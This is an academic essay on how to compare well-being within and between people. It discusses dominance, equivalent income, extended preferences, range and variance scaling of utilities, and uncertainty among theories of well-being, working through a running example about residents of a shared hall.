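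Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, gives the opposite answer from Hooker's. She thinks that relationships, achievements and the appreciation of beauty are valuable in a human life whatever a particular person thinks of them, but that they become part of someone's well-being only if he enjoys them, finds them fulfilling or otherwise views them favourably. If this holds for knowledge too, the course wouldn't benefit Chloe, and the managers have no reason *for her sake* to enrol her. Reichlin requires no favourable attitude, but he predicts that most reasonable people will acquire one once they have experienced the good, which would make cases like Chloe's rarer. He accepts that a few reasonable people may never take to a good, and maintains that it is no less good for that.

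Managers can often avoid the dispute. If Ben would learn as much as Chloe and love the course, all three philosophers have reason to favour Ben. The managers have to take sides only if Chloe would learn much more. Even then, a reason to offer her the course isn't a reason to press it on her. Badhwar points out that a theory of well-being doesn't by itself require anyone to promote other people's good, and that a sensible ethics will take account of the dangers of meddling.

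Badhwar's condition seems right for most goods, though some knowledge that people would rather not have may be an exception. If a person's attitudes help determine whether a good benefits her, they presumably also affect how much it does. Ana cares more about health than achievement, and Ben the reverse, so it seems natural to use each person's own values to determine which combinations of the two would be better for that person.

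### Dominance and respect for people's values

Two principles for using a list of goods seem safe to accept. According to *dominance*, whoever has more of every good is better off. This seems to let the managers compare Ana with Ben without deciding how much achievement a given amount of health is worth. According to *respect*, comparisons within one life should follow that person's values.

But the two principles conflict. Write (*g*₁, *g*₂) for a bundle with *g*₁ units of achievement and *g*₂ units of health. Suppose Ana values bundles at *g*₁ + 3*g*₂ and Ben values them at 3*g*₁ + *g*₂. Then:

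1. Ana with (5, 2) is better off than Ben with (4, 1), because she has more of both goods.
2. Ben is better off with (4, 1) than with (2, 6), because he values them at 13 and 12.
3. Ben with (2, 6) is better off than Ana with (1, 5), because he has more of both goods.
4. Ana is better off with (1, 5) than with (5, 2), because she values them at 16 and 11.

It follows that Ana with (5, 2) is better off than Ana with (5, 2), which is impossible. The mistake can't lie in the scale, because each person's numbers only rank bundles within that person's own life, and the argument never compares Ana's numbers with Ben's.

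Such circles are easy to construct. Ana prefers (1, 5) to (5, 2), while Ben prefers (5, 2), which he values at 17, to (1, 5), which he values at 8. Ben's preference still holds if we take one unit of each good away from (5, 2), giving (4, 1), and add one unit of each to (1, 5), giving (2, 6). Dominance then ranks Ana with (5, 2) above Ben with (4, 1), and Ben with (2, 6) above Ana with (1, 5), which completes the circle.

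Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found this tension in comparisons of living standards. As Tungodden and Vallentyne restate their theorem, no way of comparing people satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Weak dominance.** If bundle *x* has at least as much of every good as *y* and more of some, anyone with *x* is at least as well off as anyone with *y*.
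- **Minimal relativism.** There can be two bundles and two people such that one person is better off with the first bundle and the other is better off with the second.
- **Transitivity.** If one person is at least as well off as a second, and the second is at least as well off as a third, then the first is at least as well off as the third.
- **Continuity.** If someone is better off with *x* than with *y*, she would still be better off with *x* after some small reduction in every good in *x* and some small increase in every good in *y*.

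Minimal relativism requires respect for only a single disagreement about two bundles. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that the conflict remains even if dominance applies only when one person has more of *every* good. They also replace transitivity with a weaker condition, which rules out circles with at least one strict step but allows some people to be incomparable. The circle with Ana and Ben has the same structure as their proof.

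The circle is about who is better off, but a similar conflict arises over how to divide goods. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, assume that people's preferences are continuous, that people prefer more to less, and that they like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. Their theorem applies whenever at least two people's preferences can differ. It concerns transitive rankings of divisions, which may leave some divisions unranked. The *weak Pareto principle* is that a division is better than another if everyone prefers it. No ranking of all possible divisions can combine this principle with either of two others:

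- **Suppes dominance.** One division is at least as good as another if, after some reshuffling of who gets which bundle, every bundle in the first has at least as much of every good as the matching bundle in the second.
- **Transfers of bundles.** Suppose one person has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some. Moving goods from the richer person to the poorer one gives a division at least as good, provided that the richer person still has at least as much of every good.

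The first conflict is between the Pareto principle and Suppes dominance. Suppose Ana has (5, 2) and Ben has (2, 6). If they swap, her value rises from 11 to 20 and his from 12 to 17, so the swap is an improvement by the Pareto principle. But under Suppes dominance the two divisions are equally good, because they contain the same bundles.

The conflict over transfers takes longer to appear. The table uses the same values for Ana and Ben as before and shows four divisions that form a circle.

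| Division | Ana's bundle | Its value to Ana | Ben's bundle | Its value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9) | 28 | (8, 12) | 36 |
| B | (4, 10) | 34 | (5, 11) | 26 |
| C | (12, 8) | 36 | (9, 1) | 28 |
| D | (11, 5) | 26 | (10, 4) | 34 |

In division A, Ben has more of both goods. Moving (3, 1) from him to Ana produces B, so B is at least as good as A. Ana and Ben both prefer C to B. In C, Ana has more of both goods, and moving (1, 3) from her to Ben produces D, so D is at least as good as C. But both prefer A to D. An official who equalised bundles whenever he could and accepted every change that both residents wanted could move from A to B, then to C, then to D, and back to A.

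The totals in this example change from (9, 21) in A and B to (21, 9) in C and D. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that if the totals are fixed and there are only two people, the transfer principle is compatible with the Pareto principle. With three or more people, the principles conflict again.

### Ways out of the circle

The managers could use the same weights for everyone. If a unit of achievement and a unit of health each count for 1, Ana scores 7 with (5, 2) and 6 with (1, 5), while Ben scores 8 with (2, 6) and 5 with (4, 1). This removes the circle, but the managers must now judge each resident to be worse off with the bundle that resident prefers.

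A strict list theorist can accept this, since she never thought that people's values determine what is good for them, but she still has to defend the weights. Rawls faced a similar problem with primary goods, and suggested weighting them by the preferences of a representative member of the least advantaged group. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's reply that weighing different goods against each other is in principle as difficult as comparing people's well-being. Fleurbaey also discusses a dilemma that Arneson raised for Rawls. Using the same weights for everyone means judging some people's lives by someone else's idea of a good life, while using each person's own weights seems to turn Rawls's theory into one that compares welfare.

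Exact weights aren't always necessary. In the hall, quiet was the better choice at any rate above 4/3, so if every reasonable estimate lies between 1.5 and 3, the managers can choose quiet without settling on a number. Sen's **intersection approach** generalises this idea. It uses only comparisons that hold under every acceptable weighting and leaves the rest open.

The intersection approach doesn't avoid the circle by accepting incomplete comparisons. If more of each good is always better, every acceptable weighting ranks a bundle with more of every good above one with less, so the approach must also rank by dominance. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, prove that comparing people in this way is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences.

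The managers could keep dominance if they also left comparisons *within* a life incomplete. They would hold that Ana with (5, 2) is better off than Ben with (4, 1), but that neither (5, 2) nor (1, 5) is better for Ana, whatever she thinks. This theory is consistent, but it rarely helps with a conflict of interests, because each option usually offers more of a different good. It gives no answer for the hall on the objective-list figures.

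Tungodden and Vallentyne prefer to keep each person's own values and restrict dominance to people who value goods in the same way or whose values mirror each other. Ana's values mirror Ben's, because she trades achievement for health at the rate at which he trades health for achievement. So Ana with (5, 2) is as well off as Ben with (2, 5). Ben values (2, 5) at 11 and (4, 1) at 13, so with (4, 1) he is better off than Ana with (5, 2), even though she has more of both goods. This seems fair to both of them, but few pairs of people have values that mirror each other. Tungodden and Vallentyne admit that their method leaves everyone else uncompared, which they regard as a serious problem.

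They also give a direct argument against dominance. One person has 100 oranges and 1 apple, and cares almost only about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost only about oranges. It is hard to believe that the first person is better off just because she has slightly more of each. The argument is convincing for fruit but less so for health or knowledge, where a list theorist can reply that a good doesn't lose its value because someone takes little interest in it.

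If the managers give up dominance, they can compare people using a **reference bundle**. Suppose it contains one unit of each good. For each person, the managers find the number *m* such that she would be equally content with her actual bundle and with *m* units of each good. Ana values *m* units of each at 4*m*, and so does Ben, which gives:

| Situation | Value to the person | *m* |
|---|---|---|
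| Ana with (1, 5) | 16 | 4 |
| Ben with (4, 1) | 13 | 3.25 |
| Ben with (2, 6) | 12 | 3 |
| Ana with (5, 2) | 11 | 2.75 |

The comparisons no longer form a cycle, and they rank each person's situations in the order that person prefers. Both earlier judgements based on dominance have reversed.

**Equivalent income**, which Fleurbaey has defended, works on the same principle but fixes everything except income at a reference level. If the reference is full health, a person's equivalent income is the income that would be just as good for her, in her own judgment, if she were fully healthy. Suppose Ana earns £2,200 a month and would give up to £1,000 of it to be cured, so her equivalent income is £1,200. Ben earns £2,000 and is slightly more ill, but he would give up only £300, so his is £1,700. Ben counts as better off, though he has less money and worse health. Dominance still holds among people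 in full health, since whoever earns more is better off. Fleurbaey similarly concludes that dominance "can be partly salvaged".

Another theorem of Fleurbaey's explains why it is hard to avoid judging people by situations they aren't in. It concerns measures that meet three conditions. They rate a person as equally well off with any two bundles between which she is indifferent. They use only her ranking of bundles, and no numbers for how satisfied she is. And they ignore all her attitudes to bundles except her level of satisfaction with the one she has. Fleurbaey proves that any such measure rates everyone with at least some goods as equally well off. A useful measure therefore has to violate at least one condition. Equivalent income violates the third, because it depends on how Ana would feel about being healthy and poorer.

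The choice of reference can change who counts as worse off. If the reference bundle has three units of achievement for every unit of health, Ana gets 6 from each bundle and Ben gets 10. Ana with (5, 2) then has the equivalent of about 1.8 reference bundles, and Ben with (4, 1) has 1.3, so she is now better off. A reference rich in achievement makes Ben look worse off because he values achievement so highly that fewer of these bundles match what he has. Tungodden and Vallentyne object that no single reference bundle can be neutral between all ways of valuing goods. A bundle with one unit of each good may treat Ana and Ben alike, but another pair whose values mirror each other may need a different bundle. Full health is easier to defend as a reference than most, since nearly everyone would choose it, but choosing it as the reference is still a moral judgment.

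Equivalent income also brings back the problem of people who have adapted to deprivation. If Ben would pay little for a cure because he is used to being ill, the measure makes him look better off than Ana, and she gets the help. A list theorist will object, with some justification, that he is still ill. So the managers have reason to check why someone gives a good so little weight before relying on equivalent income, though checking will reintroduce some of the judgements about what people *should* value that the measure was meant to avoid.

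### Promoting what people see as good for them

The philosophers Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend **pragmatic subjectivism**, a view about public policy that avoids choosing a list. On this view, a government that tries to promote well-being should promote what its beneficiaries themselves see as good for them. The view leaves open what well-being is, so a list theorist could accept it if she thought that officials had no right to impose her list or would apply it badly.

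Pragmatic subjectivism gives weight to people's own views of their well-being, not to everything they want. If Desdemona wants an even split of the cake because it is fair, not because it is good for her, that wish isn't part of her view of her well-being. Chloe doesn't think the astronomy course would be good for her, so pragmatic subjectivism implies that the managers should spend the money on something else.

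Badhwar raises two objections to policies of this kind. One is that people disagree about well-being and a state can't have a different policy for each of them, so any policy will favour some people's views over others'. This is a serious difficulty for the hall, which can have only one rule. It is less serious for a cash grant or a choice of courses, which can help people pursue different goods, though even a grant will favour people whose values are cheap to satisfy.

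Her other objection is that some people's values don't deserve support. Someone may think his life would go best if he could discriminate against members of certain groups, or get special favours from the state. A pragmatic subjectivist can reply that a state may refuse to support unjust aims without denying that these aims are part of someone's view of his own good. This seems right, but it means officials need moral standards of their own as well as people's views of their well-being.

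If we defer to each person's view, we can compare outcomes within one life more easily than between lives. Suppose one policy would give Ana (1, 5) and Ben (2, 6), and another would give Ana (5, 2) and Ben (4, 1). By their own values, the first policy is better for Ana by 5 and worse for Ben by 1. These differences don't settle which policy is better overall, because we could just as well write Ben's values as 30*g*₁ + 10*g*₂. He would rank every bundle exactly as before, but his loss would be 10, which is larger than Ana's gain.

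## Putting different people's well-being on one scale

If multiplying Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, the managers can't work out from his preferences alone how much his loss matters compared with Ana's gain. Perhaps they haven't asked him enough. A ranking gives only the order of the options, but a person's preferences between gambles also indicate how far apart the options are for that person.

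Suppose the managers consider a third rule, which lets the choir rehearse until nine. Ana likes quiet best and late rehearsals least, and she is indifferent between the nine o'clock rule and a gamble with a 70% chance of quiet and a 30% chance of late rehearsals. If quiet is 1 for her and late rehearsals are 0, the nine o'clock rule is 0.7. Ben's preferences are reversed, so late rehearsals are 1 for him and quiet is 0. He is indifferent between the nine o'clock rule and a gamble with a 40% chance of late rehearsals and a 60% chance of quiet, so the rule is 0.4 for him.

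Economists call numbers like these *utilities*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, some function *u* represents them, meaning that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. But if *u* does this, so does

*v*(*x*) = *k*·*u*(*x*) + *c*

for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. The expected value of *v* is just *k* times the expected value of *u*, plus *c*, so every gamble keeps its place in the order.

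These changes preserve the ratio between Ana's steps. On every such scale, her step from late rehearsals to nine o'clock is 7/3 times as large as her step from nine o'clock to quiet. Philosophers dispute whether that ratio measures how much better off each step would make her, since it might instead reflect a dislike of taking risks. But no comparison of her steps with Ben's stays the same across these changes. The table multiplies Ben's utilities by *k* and adds them to Ana's.

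| Rule | Total | *k* = ½ | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Rehearsals until nine | 0.7 + 0.4*k* | 0.9 | **1.1** | 1.5 |
| Late rehearsals | *k* | 0.5 | 1 | **2** |

Each rule wins for some value of *k*, and all three values describe the same preferences. Adding a constant to Ben's utilities wouldn't change which rule wins, though it could change whether he looks worse off than Ana.

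Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, consider the view that there are no facts about how different people's well-being compares, and find it implausible. They note that they themselves are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome, and that a donor who gives $5 towards mosquito nets loses far less well-being than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Some economists have tried to give policy advice without such comparisons by asking whether the winners from a policy *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this in effect assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, however rich they are.

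Hedonists have trouble measuring what they want to compare, whereas someone who starts from separate preference rankings doesn't seem to have anything to measure. For a hedonist, the intensity of Ana's discomfort and the intensity of Ben's are both facts about experience, so it makes sense to ask which is greater even if nobody can find out. Greaves and Lederman suggest that a hedonist could base the comparison on similarities between brain states. If Ben's brain were in exactly the state Ana's is in when noise keeps her awake, it would be hard to believe that he felt only half as bad. But real brains differ, and to learn which differences affect intensity, researchers would probably have to ask people how intense their feelings are and assume that they all use the words or numbers in the same way.

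### Preferring to be someone else

John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that preferences can be used to compare different people's well-being if they cover more than a person's own options. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena and Laurence are in a restaurant, where she prefers meat and he prefers fish. Each may also have an **extended preference**, such as one between *being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat* and *being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish*. Someone who ranks all such alternatives has compared Makena's situation with Laurence's. If that person also ranks gambles between the alternatives, a single utility function covers both people.

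It is hard to say what Makena prefers when she prefers being Laurence. She can't want Makena to be identical to Laurence, because she knows this is impossible. Voorhoeve suggested asking what she would hope to discover if she had amnesia and didn't know which of them she was. Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary. They compare her preference with a belief in an example from John Perry, who noticed that a shopper was spilling sugar in a supermarket and only later realised that *he himself* was the shopper. His new belief was about his own place in the world, and a preference can be about this too. People also often have preferences they know won't be satisfied. Makena can prefer to be cured of an illness while knowing that she will stay ill.

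Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but rejects Harsanyi's way of forming them, which was to put oneself in another person's shoes. Adler has two objections:

- **Some attributes are out of reach.** An observer born in 1980 can't imagine *herself* living in the first century BC if the time of her birth is essential to who she is.
- **Some preferences have nothing to do with well-being.** An observer who cares about everyone equally may not mind whether she is the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society. It doesn't follow that they are equally well off.

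Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. His observer asks which outcomes she herself would prefer out of care for Makena, rather than imagining becoming Makena. Darwall defines welfare in much the same way. To compare Makena with Laurence, the observer also relies on her own judgements about how well off each of them is.

Greaves and Lederman object that those judgements are beliefs, and that Adler has therefore given up on deriving comparisons from preferences. This is a serious objection for anyone trying to explain well-being entirely in terms of preferences. It matters less to the hall's managers, who could use a sympathetic observer's judgement if it were reliable, though they would still want to know what made it correct.

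Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that Adler's model, like Harsanyi's, can't compare the strength of different people's preferences. Adler aims to compare differences in well-being as well as levels. But a utility function built from an observer's preferences measures how strongly *the observer* prefers one life to another, which may not match how strongly Makena wants meat.

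### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

Harsanyi thought that all rational and fully informed people would have the same extended preferences. People's tastes have causes, such as their genes and upbringing, and he argued that if we include these causes in the description of each life, people will agree about which life is preferable. Greaves and Lederman reply, following the philosopher John Broome, that these causes still affect people's preferences even when the description includes them. Suppose Olga values intellectual achievement over money, while Neil has the opposite priority. Whatever made Olga value achievement also makes her prefer the whole package of an academic's life, values and upbringing to the whole package of a banker's.

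If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking of how well off people are. Two principles seem essential for a preference theorist. Of two lives Neil could lead, the better one for him is the one *he* prefers. And if everyone would rather be one person in her situation than another person in his, the first person is better off.

These principles can conflict. Suppose that Neil would be a more successful academic than Olga, that Olga would be a more successful banker than Neil, and that they rank the four possible lives as follows.

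| Rank | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neil as an academic | Olga as a banker |
| 2 | Olga as an academic | Neil as a banker |
| 3 | Olga as a banker | Neil as an academic |
| 4 | Neil as a banker | Olga as an academic |

Then:

1. Olga as an academic is better off than Olga as a banker, because she prefers it.
2. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both would rather be her.
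3. Neil as a banker is better off than Neil as an academic, because he prefers it.
4. Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both would rather be him.

Olga as an academic is therefore better off than herself. A similar circle arose when the managers compared Ana and Ben by their bundles of health and achievement.

To avoid it, a preference theorist can adopt the **principle of acceptance**, which requires everyone's rational extended preferences between Neil's possible lives to follow Neil's own. Olga then can't rank Neil as an academic above Neil as a banker. Greaves and Lederman argue that a preference theorist might take three positions on this principle, and that all three are bad.

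A theorist who requires only that rational people be consistent and know the ordinary facts can't defend the principle of acceptance. Harsanyi defended it as a form of consumer sovereignty, the view that each person's interests depend on that person's own preferences. But Quinn can respect Petra's right to order meat and still prefer being Petra eating fish to being Petra eating meat. Olga may think so little of bankers' values that she would want them frustrated even if they were her own. Without the principle, the theorist risks having to say that Neil is better off in a life he likes less, and a theory that says this is no longer a preference theory of well-being.

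The theorist could also require that if one life is at least as good as another, every rational and fully informed person likes it at least as much. Such a person knows which lives are better, and it seems irrational to prefer a life one knows to be worse. This requirement supports the principle of acceptance, because Neil's preference makes banking better for him, and Olga must then agree. But it also implies that whenever two such people have opposite preferences between two lives, neither life is better, and they aren't equally good either.

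This may be acceptable for Olga and Neil, but in a large population someone will nearly always disagree. For example, if one rational person thinks education is bad for people, more education never makes one person better off than another who is otherwise the same. If each of a million people independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disagreeing with a comparison, the chance that nobody disagrees is about 1 in 22,000. Adler seems to face a similar difficulty in *Well-Being and Equity*, where one person is at least as well off as another only if the utility functions drawn from everyone's informed extended preferences all agree. How many comparisons his rule allows depends on how much closer people's preferences would become with full information.

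Finally, the theorist could require people's extended preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. Everyone would then have the same rational preferences, as Harsanyi hoped, and at least one of Olga and Neil would be irrational. Greaves and Lederman point out that Robert's rational preferences would depend partly on Sarah's preferences, even if he had no interest in her, because he couldn't count as rational unless they agreed. His rational preferences might also have little to do with what he values. The explanation would also be circular, since a life would be better because rational people prefer it, and people would count as rational only if they preferred the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining 1 + 1 = 2 by what a rational person believes, and then defining a rational person as someone whose mathematical beliefs are true.

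The circularity seems the most damaging of these problems, because it leaves Olga and Neil with no way to find out which of them is mistaken. A majority vote would at least give an answer, but if rational preferences have to follow the result, the losers count as irrational merely because they were outvoted.

Combining the rankings is also difficult for a reason unrelated to acceptance. *Aggregating extended preferences*, a companion paper by the same philosophers, connects this difficulty to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining people's rankings. The paper recommends giving up one of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the comparison of two alternatives to depend only on how people rank those two.

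### Other sources for a common scale

Greaves and Lederman sketch two alternatives. A **structuralist** derives the common scale from the structure of each person's own ranking. The simplest version numbers each person's options from worst to best and treats equal positions as equal well-being. If the hall's three possible rules are quiet, rehearsals until nine o'clock and late rehearsals, Ana's positions for them are 3, 2 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 2 and 3, so every rule gets a total of 4. The method ignores how far apart the options are, and someone could widen the gap between nine o'clock and late by listing more closing times between them.

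A **primitivist** holds that there are basic facts about how strongly people want things, and that these facts are comparable between people. We say, for example, that one child wants a second scoop of ice cream more than another child does. If such statements are literally true, desire theorists, much like hedonists, have something to compare and must find a way to measure it. The earlier figures for strength of desire rely on this assumption. Greaves and Lederman think the approach deserves more work, and recommend that preference theorists pursue one of these alternatives instead of extended preferences.

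Gandjour also discusses an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson. To make sense of other people's behaviour, we have to assume that their minds are somewhat like ours, and Davidson thought that this already involves comparing their minds with ours. In a later version by Rossi, we assume that people in the same circumstances would form the same preferences. Gandjour objects that this doesn't let us compare people in *different* circumstances, and Ana is ill while Ben is healthy. We could compare how much Ben would want quiet if he were as ill as Ana with how much he now wants to sing. But this treats Ana as if she were Ben with an illness, and it requires comparing Ben's preferences before and after a large change in his life, which was already difficult in the case of the artist who might become a banker.

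### Scaling by range and by variance

Structuralists can also use utilities instead of positions. Suppose two people must choose one of four options. Person 1 has utilities (1, 0.1, 0, 0) for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and person 2 has (0, 1, 1, 0). Each list comes from one person's preferences between gambles, so the two people's units are not yet comparable.

**Range scaling** makes the distance between each person's best and worst options equal to 1. Both lists already meet this condition, so we can add them as they stand. **Variance scaling** makes the spread of each person's utilities equal, by dividing each list by its standard deviation, σ. For a list of *n* utilities with mean *m*,

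σ = √[Σ(*u*ᵢ − *m*)² / *n*].

This is about 0.42 for person 1 and exactly 0.5 for person 2. The totals are:

| Scaling | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | **1.10** | 1.00 | 0 |
| Variance | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0 |

Option *a* beats *b* when a unit of person 1's utility counts for more than 10/9 of a unit of person 2's. Range scaling counts the two units equally, so it picks *b*. Variance scaling gives person 1's unit about 1.19 times as much weight, so it picks *a*. Person 1's unit gets more weight because person 1 cares a great deal about one option and hardly at all about the others, which makes the standard deviation smaller, and dividing by a smaller number gives larger scaled utilities.

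Range scaling places everyone's best and worst options one point apart, which seems fair because nobody gets more influence by wanting things more intensely. Some elections similarly have voters score each candidate between fixed limits. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that range scaling gives too much influence to anyone who, like person 2, sorts the options into two groups. Such a person uses the full range in many choices, while someone with a few extreme likes and dislikes uses only a small part of it in most choices.

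One argument for variance scaling starts from the idea that different parties should have an equal say. The argument is mainly about moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people. Someone who gives every option the same utility has no effect on the choice, so one could measure a person's say by the straight-line distance between her utilities and the nearest list in which all the numbers are equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of her utilities. The distance is 0.84 for person 1 and 1 for person 2, and variance scaling makes the distances equal.

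This argument depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest gap between a person's list and the nearest uniform one, both people are already 0.5 away, and range scaling gives them an equal say. If it is the sum of the gaps, person 1 is 1.1 away and person 2 is 2 away, which supports a third method. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

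They have another argument, based on voting power. They consider giving one party a tiny amount of extra weight when we know almost nothing about what the others want. Under certain assumptions about this ignorance, variance scaling is the only method that makes the expected benefit of the extra weight the same for every party, with each party's benefit measured in its own rescaled utilities. If we count only the chance of changing the result, and not how much the change is worth, a method based on the average difference between pairs of options makes that chance the same for every party. They prefer variance scaling partly because both arguments support it. This is a reasonable case for variance as a way to divide influence, but someone who thinks influence should depend on need has no reason to accept either argument.

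### The list of options

Both methods depend on which options are on the list. Option *d* is worst or equal worst for both people, so neither would choose it. But if we remove it, the standard deviations become about 0.45 and 0.47, and variance scaling switches from favouring *a* to favouring *b*, by 2.34 to 2.22.

That change doesn't affect range scaling, but others do. If we add an option *e* that gives person 1 nothing and would be a disaster for person 2 (utility −1), person 2's range becomes 2. Each difference in his utility then counts half as much as before, and *a* beats *b* by 0.4. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore affect the result, even by adding one that would never win.

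People can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If person 1 claims that *b* is worth 0 to him instead of 0.1, range scaling gives a three-way tie between *a*, *b* and *c* instead of choosing *b*. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by someone who worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on these methods, a scaling method can't be immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives if it never chooses an option when another is better for everyone and doesn't simply follow one party.

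Rescaling separately for every decision can also make a group's choices circular, even when each person's preferences are consistent. When there are only two options, range and variance scaling both give everyone who isn't indifferent an equal vote. Suppose ten tenants compare A, B and C two at a time. Four prefer C to B to A, three prefer A to C to B, and three prefer B to A to C. B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four.

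Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore recommend scaling each party's utilities once, over all the decisions that might arise. This removes the circularity and lets some decisions matter more to one party than to another. But it requires a list of possible decisions and a probability for each, and they admit that people would often have little idea how to apply the method. They describe what makes a choice correct and leave open what procedure people should follow.

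### Equal influence and equal well-being

The hall example shows why these methods may not measure well-being. If the managers rescale each resident's pleasure figures over only the two original rules, the difference between the rules becomes the same size for every resident. The method then amounts to a majority vote, which favours rehearsals, and ignores how much more Ana has at stake than Chloe.

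Scaling over all possible decisions reduces this error but can create another. Suppose Ana's illness brings severe lows and great relief, so her well-being across possible situations has a standard deviation of 20, while Chloe's life is more even and her standard deviation is 5. Ana's gain of 6 becomes 6/20 = 0.3, and Chloe's loss of 1 becomes 1/5 = 0.2. Ana has six times as much at stake in the hall as Chloe, but the method gives her interest only 1.5 times the weight because she also has a lot at stake elsewhere.

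A defender of scaling can reply that it isn't meant to measure well-being. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish the claim that rescaled numbers show how utilities really compare from the claim that we should rescale them for fairness, whatever the real comparison is. We might do this to stop a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, from deciding everything. Or we might think there is no real comparison and still need a fair way to reach agreement.

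These are good reasons to rescale when people share control over a decision, as when friends choose a film. They are weaker when someone else is deciding how to help. A doctor with one dose of painkiller should give it to the patient in agony, not count his pain half as much because he has more of it. Variance scaling also can't identify which patient is worse off, since it only fixes the size of a unit.

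### Uncertainty about what well-being is

Even if the managers could compare Ana with Ben perfectly on each theory of well-being, they might not know which theory is true. On the pleasure figures quiet wins by 2, and on the figures for strength of desire rehearsals win by 4. A natural approach is to weight each result by the probability of the theory behind it. If hedonism and desire theory are equally likely, and one point of pleasure is worth *r* points of desire, the expected advantage of quiet is

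½ × 2*r* − ½ × 4 = *r* − 2.

Quiet wins if *r* is greater than 2. But neither theory specifies *r*, just as neither person's utility function determines how many of Ana's units equal one of Ben's.

The managers could try to fix *r* by finding a benefit that is equally large on both theories. Quiet is worth 6 points of pleasure and 4 of desire to Ana, so using her benefit gives *r* = 4/6, and rehearsals win. Rehearsals are worth 3 points of pleasure and 7 of desire to Ben, so using his benefit gives *r* = 7/3, and quiet wins. In both cases, the person whose benefit is used to set *r* gets the rule that is worse for them.

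Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give a similar example with two moral theories. Average utilitarianism evaluates a population by its average well-being, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we treat the two as agreeing about worlds with only one person, the stakes in a world of billions are far higher under the total theory than under the average theory. Someone who thought the total theory unlikely would still have to follow it in almost every choice about population size. If we instead treat them as agreeing about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory dominates.

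Range scaling doesn't solve this problem. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion happy or agonised lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Range scaling makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. It therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. Under range scaling, a theory of well-being that divided all lives into worthwhile and worthless ones would have a similar advantage, which variance scaling reduces.

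The appeal to an equal say is less obviously relevant to theories than to people. Ben can complain if the managers give him less influence than Ana, but nobody wrongs hedonism by giving it less influence than desire theory. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. Their better argument is the practical one that, without some limit, a theory almost nobody believes could determine every decision merely because its stakes are so high.

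If the managers scale the theories using only the two rules for the hall, the choice between the rules counts equally under each theory, so they should follow whichever theory they think more likely. If they are 51% confident in hedonism, they should choose quiet. This method is easy to apply, but it ignores the possibility that the choice is trivial under one theory and very serious under the other.

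### Life satisfaction as a common scale

Social scientists often avoid these problems by asking people to put themselves on a scale. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", which people answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Plant writes in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that the question generally takes 30 seconds or less to answer. A detailed measure of happiness, for which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one, takes about 40 minutes.

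Using the answers doesn't commit anyone to the view that well-being *is* life satisfaction. Plant argues that this view is the same as a desire theory that counts only **global desires**, which are desires about one's life as a whole. He can't see how someone could judge her life overall except by comparing it with how she wants it to go. Derek Parfit distinguished global desires from local ones, such as wanting a drug now. In his example, an addict has a strong desire for a drug every morning and can always satisfy it, but few of us think becoming addicted would make our lives better. A theory that counts only global desires can explain this.

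Haybron argued that desire theories differ from life-satisfaction theories because a desire can be satisfied without the person noticing, whereas life satisfaction is a state of mind. Plant replies that both theories have versions that don't fit this contrast. Some desire theorists require a person to believe that she has what she wants, and some life-satisfaction theorists don't count satisfaction that rests on ignorance. This answers Haybron, but it doesn't quite show that judging a life and wanting it to go a certain way are the same thing, since someone might judge her life by standards she no longer cares about.

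Plant rejects the view under either name. If a person's well-being is whatever she judges it to be, she can make her life go perfectly by deciding that it does, even for an irrelevant reason such as Paris being the capital of France. A dog, which can't evaluate its life as a whole, would have no well-being at all, so setting it on fire wouldn't make it worse off. Similarly, a tenant with severe dementia may be unable to answer a survey about his well-being, and a policy based only on the answers would leave him out.

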